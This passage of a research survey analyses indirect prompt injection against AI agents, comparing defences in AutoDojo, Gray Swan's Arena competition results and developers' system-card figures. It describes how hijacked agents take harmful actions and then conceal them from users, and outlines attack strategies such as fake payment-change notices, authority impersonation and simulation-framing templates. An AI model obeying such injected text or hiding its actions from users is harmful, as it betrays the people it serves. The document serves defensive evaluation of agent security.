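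The participants didn't know which defences they might face, so they succeeded by revising their attempts rather than by designing attacks around a particular defence. Their success rate per submission is a poor measure of how well the defences work. In the challenge that used PromptGuard, participants had a higher success rate with the filter than without it on five of the six models. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how they used their attempts.

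### A cheaper attacker

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs, because most of their scenarios require the attacker to add a step to the agent's plan, which these designs prevent. Their results therefore provide no evidence about most system-level defences. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such designs on tasks where the plan depends partly on the data.

*AutoDojo*, from June 2026, tests four of these defences and six model-level ones. Its attacker is much weaker. It plants a single injection where agents serving several users will read it, without knowing what the users have asked for or which defence is in place. It learns only how many agents followed the injection, as a thief could by counting payments into an account. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, looks at a ranking of earlier attempts, suggests why some did better, and writes a new injection. The ranking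 starts with injections from existing attacks, and the attacker gets only six rounds to improve on them.

The table gives results on 389 AgentDojo cases for agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Class | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Prompting | Warning before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
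| Prompting | Spotlighting (delimiting) | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Filter | DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| System-level | Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| System-level | DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| System-level | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| System-level | ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

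DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions from tool results. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content.

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one, partly because the test requires the attacker to submit a new injection even if an old one worked better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher of the two success rates is a better measure of how vulnerable each defence is.

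The two prompting defences failed against both attacks. The filters had the largest gaps between static and adaptive results. PIGuard's was the widest: it stopped every static attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. The system-level defences did best, but CaMeL's perfect score came with a benign utility of only 26%.

These differences depend heavily on the model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time with no defence, so no defence could reduce that rate by much. Against PIGuard, it succeeded 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 28% on GPT-4o-mini. Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL kept the success rate of both attacks to 9% or less on all five models in the main tests.

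There are several reasons for caution about the system-level results. Progent and DRIFT each rely on a second language model, and the attacker practised against a cheaper second model than the one in the final test, which may have made its injections less effective. Four of *AutoDojo*'s six authors also designed ROPE. On AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the victim model, attacks rarely succeeded against Progent, but the agent completed under 2% of its users' tasks, compared with 37% without a defence.

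Attackers may also succeed more often when they can read a defence's code. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, used coding assistants such as Claude Code to study DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT and write attacks on them. This approach raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% and required only a widely available product, not a team of experts.

### Why vague requests are easier to hijack

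*AutoDojo* also breaks down its results by how much the user leaves to outside content. These are the adaptive success rates on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | User specifies everything | User leaves details open | User leaves the action open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
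| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |

If a user's request specifies everything, an injection has to make the agent do something unrelated to the request. If the request leaves details open, the attacker only has to change how the agent fills them in. If it leaves the action itself open, the attacker's action can pass for part of the request.

Filters are least useful when the user's request is vague, because the injection no longer needs to resemble a command. In one test, PIGuard removed the static attack's instructions from a bill. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary notice that the payment details had changed, so PIGuard did not remove it and the agent paid the attacker. Progent is less vulnerable because it often permits only reading when a request is vague. This stops the attacker but can also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted.

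The size of the effect is uncertain. Only four of the 57 user tasks leave the action open, and three of those are in Slack, where attacks tend to succeed more often anyway. Banking is the only setting with all three levels. With no defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks there succeeded 14%, 23% and 67% of the time as requests became vaguer, but the 67% is six successes in nine attempts, all on one user task. AgentDyn has 12 tasks that leave the action open, and the pattern held in its programming and shopping settings but not in daily life. *AutoDojo* suggests that agents in the daily life setting read similar amounts of untrusted data whatever the user asked for.

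### Unrealistic access and budgets

Real attackers can't usually see a filter's scores or an agent's reasoning, and 800 attempts on one scenario might attract attention. *AutoDojo* therefore treats Nasr and colleagues' results as evidence that attackers can break a defence in principle, and presents its own results as a more practical assessment.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the weakness of a particular attacker. This is a good reply to a designer who claims that a defence is robust, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to install a filter, because a defence that attackers can break in principle may still stop many of them.

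But their data suggest the budget wasn't the main reason for their success. Where the search attack worked, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110 for each combination of model and defence. These medians exclude scenarios in which all 800 queries failed, but most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

Extra access doesn't always help the attacker. When *AutoDojo* gave its attacker the PIGuard filter's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, the attacker's success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared two automated attacks on Qwen3-4B with no added defence. A search that used only the agent's responses and tool calls succeeded 45% of the time, while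 a gradient attack with full access to the model succeeded 24% of the time.

Being able to test attacks on the target mattered much more. Gradient attacks developed on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the search could query GPT-5 directly, 4.7% of attempts succeeded, and over four separate runs, at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the 80 task pairs. Each run took about 2.4 hours. Anyone can pay to query a commercial model, but an attacker may not be able to test attacks on the exact agent and defence that a company has built around it.

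The success rate also depended on the attacker's model. When the smaller GPT-5 Mini wrote the injections, the same search succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts against GPT-5. A defence that survives a low-budget attack this year may therefore fail against one with the same budget next year, because the attacker can switch to a better model.

### From success rates to real hijackings

None of these experiments measured how often real attackers succeed. Suppose agents read N outside items, a share q of them contain an injection, and those injections succeed at a rate s. Then

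expected number of hijackings = N × q × s

The experiments estimate s for injections the researchers chose, in scenarios where they arranged for the agent to encounter one. With N at 10 million and s at 50%, there would be five hijackings if one item in a million contained an injection, and 5,000 if one in a thousand did.

Success rates may be very different in practice, because they depend on which injections attackers use. Suppose that 95% of attackers copy well-known injections, all of which PIGuard stops, and that the other 5% adapt and succeed 71% of the time. The overall success rate would then be about 3.6%, and the filter would be well worth having if the agent could still do its job. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. But copying an adaptive injection takes no more skill than copying an old one, and *AutoDojo* comes with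 a public library of injections that it has already optimised against particular models and defences.

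## Public competitions to hijack agents

A public competition pays hundreds of people for attacks that work, so the attacks don't depend on the ideas of one small research team or the programs it builds. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Gray Swan ran in late 2025, covered only hijacking. Dziemian and colleagues published its results in March 2026, with co-authors from CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

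### How the Arena worked

Over three weeks, participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios, the agent used tools in areas such as shopping, healthcare and finance. In 15, it was a programming agent, and in the other eight, it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The programming scenarios used copies of real open-source projects and conversations based on transcripts from real coding tools.

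Each scenario started partway through a conversation, with the agent about to process something that an outsider could have written, such as a product review, a code comment or an advert on a web page. Participants could write only that text. The agent then had one turn, which could include several tool calls. The harmful action was always related to the agent's current job. For example, when a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, participants had to make it post a one-star review and tell the user that it had posted the five-star one.

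In the Arena, an attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then wrote a reply that hid it. AgentDojo has no equivalent to this concealment requirement. A program checked for the action, and a language model judge scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. The attack had to pass a threshold of 7 on each criterion. Nine of the scenarios used only one of these checks. Gray Swan removed the injection from the transcript that the judge read, which made it harder for an attack to hijack the judge as well.

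Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues count every try as an attempt, whether or not it was submitted. After removing exact duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions from 464 people. Of these, 8,648 submissions succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. CAISI rounds the figures to more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people, while Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, rounds the attempts to over 272,000.

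### Results by model

Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600 attempts) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000). The success rates against Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were 1.0% and 1.3%. Attacks on OpenAI's models also succeeded less often than attacks on most of the others.

Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios that remained after Dziemian and colleagues set aside four from a pilot round. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37, or 35%. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts may therefore still be open to a persistent attacker in about a third of the situations it faces. In the other 24 scenarios, nobody succeeded against Opus 4.5, although participants made over 300 attempts per scenario on average.

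One of the 13 models was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. Dziemian and colleagues later saved up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and 217 of these were against Meta-SecAlign. Attacks on it must therefore have succeeded in at least 25 scenarios. This fits the high success rate that Nasr and colleagues achieved against the same model with an automated search.

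The concealment rule makes these success rates lower than the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Opus 4.5 hid the attack in 24% of such cases, so given its success rate, it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Some hijackings that didn't count would have done just as much damage. For example, a user who learns from the agent's reply that it sent their files to a stranger still can't get the files back.

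Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts in the tool-use scenarios, 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in programming. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%), as was Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the programming scenarios were harder to attack because real transcripts resemble the data that developers use for safety training. If so, the other scenarios may have made agents look more vulnerable than they would be in ordinary use.

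### Capability and robustness

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded on each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, which means attacks tended to succeed less often on models with higher scores, but the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2.

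This correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.3), but a moderate link is still possible. With only 13 models, the correlation would have had to be stronger than about −0.55 to reach the usual threshold for significance. Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones did tend to be more robust, as with the three Claude models and two of Amazon's Nova models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains its models affects robustness more than the models' capability does. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary training while holding capability constant.

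Anthropic proposed the competition, helped to design it and made the models with the lowest rates. Participants couldn't tell which models were Anthropic's, because the website gave the models random names that differed from person to person. Most models also faced between 130 and 160 people. These precautions make it unlikely that participants tried less hard against particular developers' models, but the scenarios may still have happened to suit some models.

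### Successes kept pace with attempts

If a model had only a few weaknesses, participants would gradually use them up, and a graph of total successes against total attempts would flatten. For all 13 models, the graph stayed roughly straight. In other words, after n attempts on a model with success rate r, the total was close to

successes = r × n

throughout the competition. Dziemian describes this as "no sign of a plateau" and concludes that more effort always produced more successes.

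This is evidence that three weeks of public effort didn't exhaust the texts that could hijack these models. It is weaker evidence that people kept discovering new kinds of attack, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. Somebody who changed a few words and tried again could add another success. The researchers found 63 nearly identical attacks by one person, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls and together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For some models, the graph became steeper partway through, and for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 this coincided with people discovering reusable templates.

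New scenarios also opened during the competition, so participants could try old ideas on new targets. The number of scenarios hijacked would be a better test of whether attackers were running out of ideas, because each scenario counts only once.

The success rates of different types of attack also suggest that there is no single weakness to fix. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 overlapping strategies, such as impersonating an authority, claiming an emergency or imitating the model's own reasoning. The most successful strategy worked in 4.3% of attempts, and most of the others worked in 3% to 4%. A filter that caught every attempt using the best strategy would leave attackers with many others that were nearly as good. The comparison is rough because attempts combined four strategies on average, and some people used the same one repeatedly.

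The graph covers one set of models over three weeks. Gray Swan afterwards gave developers the attacks on their own models, so developers could have trained later models on those attacks.

### Transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models, and on two that weren't in the competition, to test whether an attack that works on one model also works on others. The success rate depended heavily on which model the attack had originally worked on.

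| Model the attacks had beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the most robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weaker models rarely worked on the most robust one. Dziemian and colleagues think that only attacks exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions can overcome strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough against weaker models.

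Another possible explanation is that the scenarios differed in difficulty. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 could come only from scenarios in which somebody had hijacked it, and these may have been easier to attack on any model. The attacks on weaker models came from a wider range of scenarios. Comparing success rates within the same scenarios would show how much of the difference came from the attacks themselves. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may have inflated transfer.

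If the pattern holds, practising on a cheap open model won't help an attacker much against the best commercial ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that attacks optimised on Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an attack that beats the most robust model is likely to work on many others. Gray Swan used the same pattern to decide what to publish. It released 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, and shared the more dangerous ones only with developers and the two government institutes.

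Because of this pattern, a strong new model can do well against a set of old attacks mainly by resisting ones that were never good enough for a model of its class. The 2,679 attacks became a benchmark that some developers now use to report on their models, but only 44 of them had ever succeeded against Opus 4.5, compared with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The saved attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark included 344 attacks that had already beaten the older model, but this could explain only part of the gap. Even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks must also have worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better at resisting these attacks, but nobody had tried to write new ones for it, so 16% is only a lower bound on the success rate an attacker could achieve.

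### How the conditions affected the rates

Participants knew the conversation and the target action, and Gray Swan asked companies to turn off any filters that normally screen their models' inputs or outputs. Both conditions would tend to raise the success rate.

Other conditions would tend to lower it. The concealment rule excluded many hijackings, and participants got only one turn, so they couldn't plant a second message that responded to what the agent had just done. In ordinary use, an attacker may be able to do that by sending another email.

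Only three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, ran with extended reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so reasoning isn't enough to make a model safe. It may still help a little. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the saved attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without.

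The 50 most active people, about one in nine participants, accounted for about 88% of attempts and a similar share of successes. The results therefore depend a great deal on what those people chose to do. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for tool-use scenarios. The real uncertainty is larger, because thousands of attempts by the same few people, often with similar texts, provide less information than the same number of independent attempts.

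Dziemian argues that 0.5% is a serious risk because an agent may process thousands of outside items a day. But few of those will contain an injection, let alone one written for that exact conversation.

Attackers can succeed more often than the human results suggest. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of the Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it hadn't trained on, while people had succeeded in only a small share of them. OpenAI ran this comparison itself. The 84% is a share of scenarios, so it isn't comparable with the Arena's success rates per attempt.

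### Earlier and later competitions

Gray Swan had run a larger competition, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, with the AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to elicit 44 types of harmful behaviour from 22 models, and that 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, puts the number of participants at nearly 2,000.

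About 3.4% of those attempts succeeded, close to the Arena's 3.2%, but agents may still have improved in between, because the competitions differed. According to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, the 2025 challenge allowed direct attacks, in which the participant wrote to the agent as its user, as well as indirect ones. It also had no concealment rule and tested different models. Its results also depend heavily on the measure used. The summary of a talk by Gray Swan's Andy Zou, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives both an attack success rate of 100% for Gray Swan's tests of agents and a rate of one violation for every 25 chats. The 100% figure presumably means that every agent failed eventually.

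After the first Arena, Gray Swan planned to hold a new round every quarter, with new scenarios and current models, but it has held them more often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The scenarios focus on harm that is hard to reverse, such as stolen or deleted data, compromised systems and unwanted payments.

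In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a bug bounty called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. It lasts three weeks and targets production harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a finished product. The attacks take place in sandboxes. Its results should be a better guide to the security of the products people use than those of the first Arena, because a harness can block an action even after an injection has hijacked the model. They will be harder to interpret as evidence about the models, since either the model or the harness could have stopped a failed attack.

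Comparisons between rounds also have to account for changes in who takes part. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) interviewed Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, who said that developers had made their models substantially more robust since the company's first competition in 2024. He also said that attacking agents now takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. More robust models and fewer skilled attackers would each lower the success rate.

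Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed the launch of the bug bounty in early November 2026, but no results. In December, Gray Swan (2026) announced a public tracker of AI safety tests, including one for indirect prompt injection. The announcement contained no injection scores or bug bounty results.

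## Developers' own test results from one model to the next

With each major model, AI companies usually publish a system card, a long document that describes how they tested the model's abilities and safety. System cards often contain the newest results on hijacking, and some show how much the safeguards in the company's own products help. However, the company that sells the model also chooses the tests and decides which results to publish.

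### Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes results on a benchmark of attacks from Gray Swan's competition in the first quarter of 2026. Participants wrote injections for 28 scenarios in which the attacker aimed to cause harm that is hard to reverse. The testers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

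| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker therefore had a better chance with one attempt against Sol than with 15 against Opus 5.

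Anthropic tested the Claude models with no added safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Any such safeguards would have favoured the competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is too small to mean much with only 28 scenarios.

Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because participants in the competition had attacked that model directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same disadvantage when Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks saved from the first Arena. Opus 5 had an advantage because it came out after the competition and nobody had written any of the 1,130 attacks for it, so 2.0% is only a lower bound on what a new attack could achieve. Anthropic says in the same system card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense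 of security".

### Repeated attempts

In late 2025, Anthropic reported similar figures for Claude Opus 4.5, but on an older Gray Swan benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. Rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been

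within 10 attempts: 1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38%

within 100 attempts: 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%

The reported rate is slightly lower than this after 10 attempts and much lower after 100. The main reason is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario i has a success rate of pᵢ on each attempt, and there are n scenarios, then

average success within k attempts = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Attacks succeed in the easy scenarios within the first few attempts, so further attempts there don't raise the average, and they may never succeed in the hard ones. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never in the other 37%. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe. Similarity between attempts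 could also have slowed the rise.

Estimating the single-attempt success rate from the 100-attempt figure would be just as misleading. If attempts were independent, a 1% success rate on each would give a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the actual average on one attempt was nearly 5%.

The newer benchmark shows the same effect:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15, if independent | Within 15, reported |
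|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |

The published figures for Opus 5 stop at 15 attempts, so they don't show what a more persistent attacker could do. They would fit a model with a single weak scenario out of 28, in which each attempt succeeded 5.6% of the time. The average success rate across scenarios could then never rise above 3.6%, however many attempts the attacker made. But allowing for rounding, the figures would also roughly fit a model with small weaknesses in half the scenarios, whose average could pass 10% within 100 attempts. A developer could fix the first model by removing one capability or adding one approval step, while the second would need better resistance almost everywhere.

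### GPT-6 Astra and a different set of attacks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, also uses attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Attacks succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how Astra compares with Opus 5, because OpenAI added some attacks from the April competition, bringing its set to 1,810, and tested Astra with safeguards switched on.

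Sol is the only model with a published rate on both sets, 20.0% on Anthropic's and 27.0% on OpenAI's. If OpenAI's newer set were harder for every model by the same proportion, which may not be the case, Astra would have scored about 6% on Anthropic's set, three times Opus 5's rate. OpenAI also notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of them, so the two companies may not have tested the same version of Sol.

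OpenAI's internal tests use attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, compared with a factor of about three on Gray Swan's attacks. The two measures count different numbers of attempts, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, and a model may resist attacks like those in its training better than attacks written by outsiders.

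The choice of test can even reverse the order of the models. TechRepublic reports OpenAI's internal results for all three versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI published in August, and Anthropic's card gives their rates on Gray Swan's attacks:

| Model | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
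| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the hardest of the three models to hijack in OpenAI's tests but by far the least robust on Gray Swan's benchmark. Repeated attempts could produce some of this reversal if Luna's weaknesses were spread over more scenarios. Even so, a buyer who saw only one set of results could pick the wrong model.

Both companies have also dropped older tests that no longer distinguished between models. Anthropic retired Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which it had used for Opus 4.5, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI dropped two internal tests for the same reason, one for connectors to other services and one for search and function calls. Replacing an easy test makes sense, but Opus 4.5's 33.6% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

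### Coding, computer use and browsing

Results also depend on the kind of software through which an agent works. According to VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

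These last two percentages equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If the February test also had 14, the safeguards protected only three more scenarios from a persistent attacker, and a few lucky attempts could have changed the result noticeably.

The Opus 5 system card gives results for four Claude models in coding, computer use and browser use. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser tests used attacks from professional red-teamers, with 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The table shows the attack success rate per attempt for models with extended thinking, first without safeguards and then with them.

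| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |

The safeguards in coding and computer use are probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser safeguard is auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The columns don't show which surface is the most dangerous, because the attackers and safeguards differ between surfaces. A model's rank on one surface is also a poor guide to its rank on another. Mythos 5 came second on Gray Swan's benchmark and did well in coding, but the red-teamers hijacked it in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios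 when it had no safeguards.

In tests of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, turning on extended thinking cut the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%.

The success rate per attempt does not show how many scenarios are open to attack. In computer use, Opus 5's rate of 0.54% means about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. If they had been spread evenly, an attacker with 200 attempts would have had a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in any given scenario. In coding, Opus 5 had a similar rate, but attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, which fell to four with the probes in place.

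The probes don't always reduce the number of vulnerable scenarios. With probes on, the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 in computer use fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios in which an attack worked rose from seven to eight. For Mythos 5 in coding, that number rose from eight to 11. Probes are unlikely to make a model easier to hijack, so these increases are probably due to chance. The results still suggest that the probes gave little protection in those tests against an attacker with 200 attempts.

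### A better attacker or a worse model

The coding results since late 2025 seem to show Claude getting better at resisting hijacking, then much worse, then better again. Each result is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 hijacking attempts succeeded, with extended thinking and no safeguards. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a blog post that reproduces Anthropic's table.

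| Model | Share of coding scenarios hijacked within 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% |

Taken literally, this would mean that Opus 5 is easier to hijack than Opus 4.5. A more likely explanation is that the attacker became stronger, because Shade learns from experience with earlier models. If so, the 0% for Opus 4.6 meant only that Shade, as it was in February 2026, couldn't hijack the model. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 don't show which explanation is right, because a change in either the model or the attacker could have produced them.

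Comparisons within one system card are safer because the models face the same test, but even these can be unequal. For the coding test, Shade developed its attacks on an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used them on the newest ones. For computer use, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test scenarios. VentureBeat gives the same coding rates for Opus 4.8, 7.03% and 2.09%, from that model's own system card, so Anthropic knew how its models did on the coding test before it released Opus 5.

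Anthropic changed what it measures again in September 2026, with the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A classifier in Anthropic's products can pass some requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, and the injection tests now include these handoffs. The results should be closer to what users experience, but they reflect two models working together, one of which was much easier to hijack in the July tests.

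### The claim that Opus 5 has solved browser injection

The most widely repeated result for Opus 5 was its zero success rate for prompt injection attacks in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this result with OpenAI's forecast that injection may never be fully solved. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quoted Cherny at greater length, including his statement that combining the model's own resistance with probes and auto mode brought the success rate down to about zero.

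There are good reasons to take the result seriously. With auto mode on, all 1,290 attempts failed, with or without extended thinking. The attacks came from professionals. Anthropic had kept the scenarios out of the model's training and had chosen ones in which the agent always saw the injection. A program checked each outcome, rather than another model.

Safeguards have improved along with the models. In Anthropic's browser tests of late 2025, an automated attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The safeguards of the time reduced this only to 7.6%, while Anthropic's improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic still considered prompt injection far from solved. The two tests used different attacks, so the fall from 1.4% to zero doesn't measure progress, but both show that good safeguards can stop most of the attacks that get past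 the model.

However, Opus 5's zero is mainly due to auto mode. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no failures with auto mode on, although red-teamers had hijacked Mythos 5 in more than half of the scenarios without it. Opus 4.8 had one failure in 1,290 attempts with it on. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time, and The Decoder points out that Sonnet 5 did better, at 0.93%.

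Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were closer than those two rates suggest. Attacks worked at least once in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and nine against Sonnet 5. But they worked about 48 times against Opus 5 and 12 times against Sonnet 5, so most of the difference was in how often an attack worked again after it had worked once.

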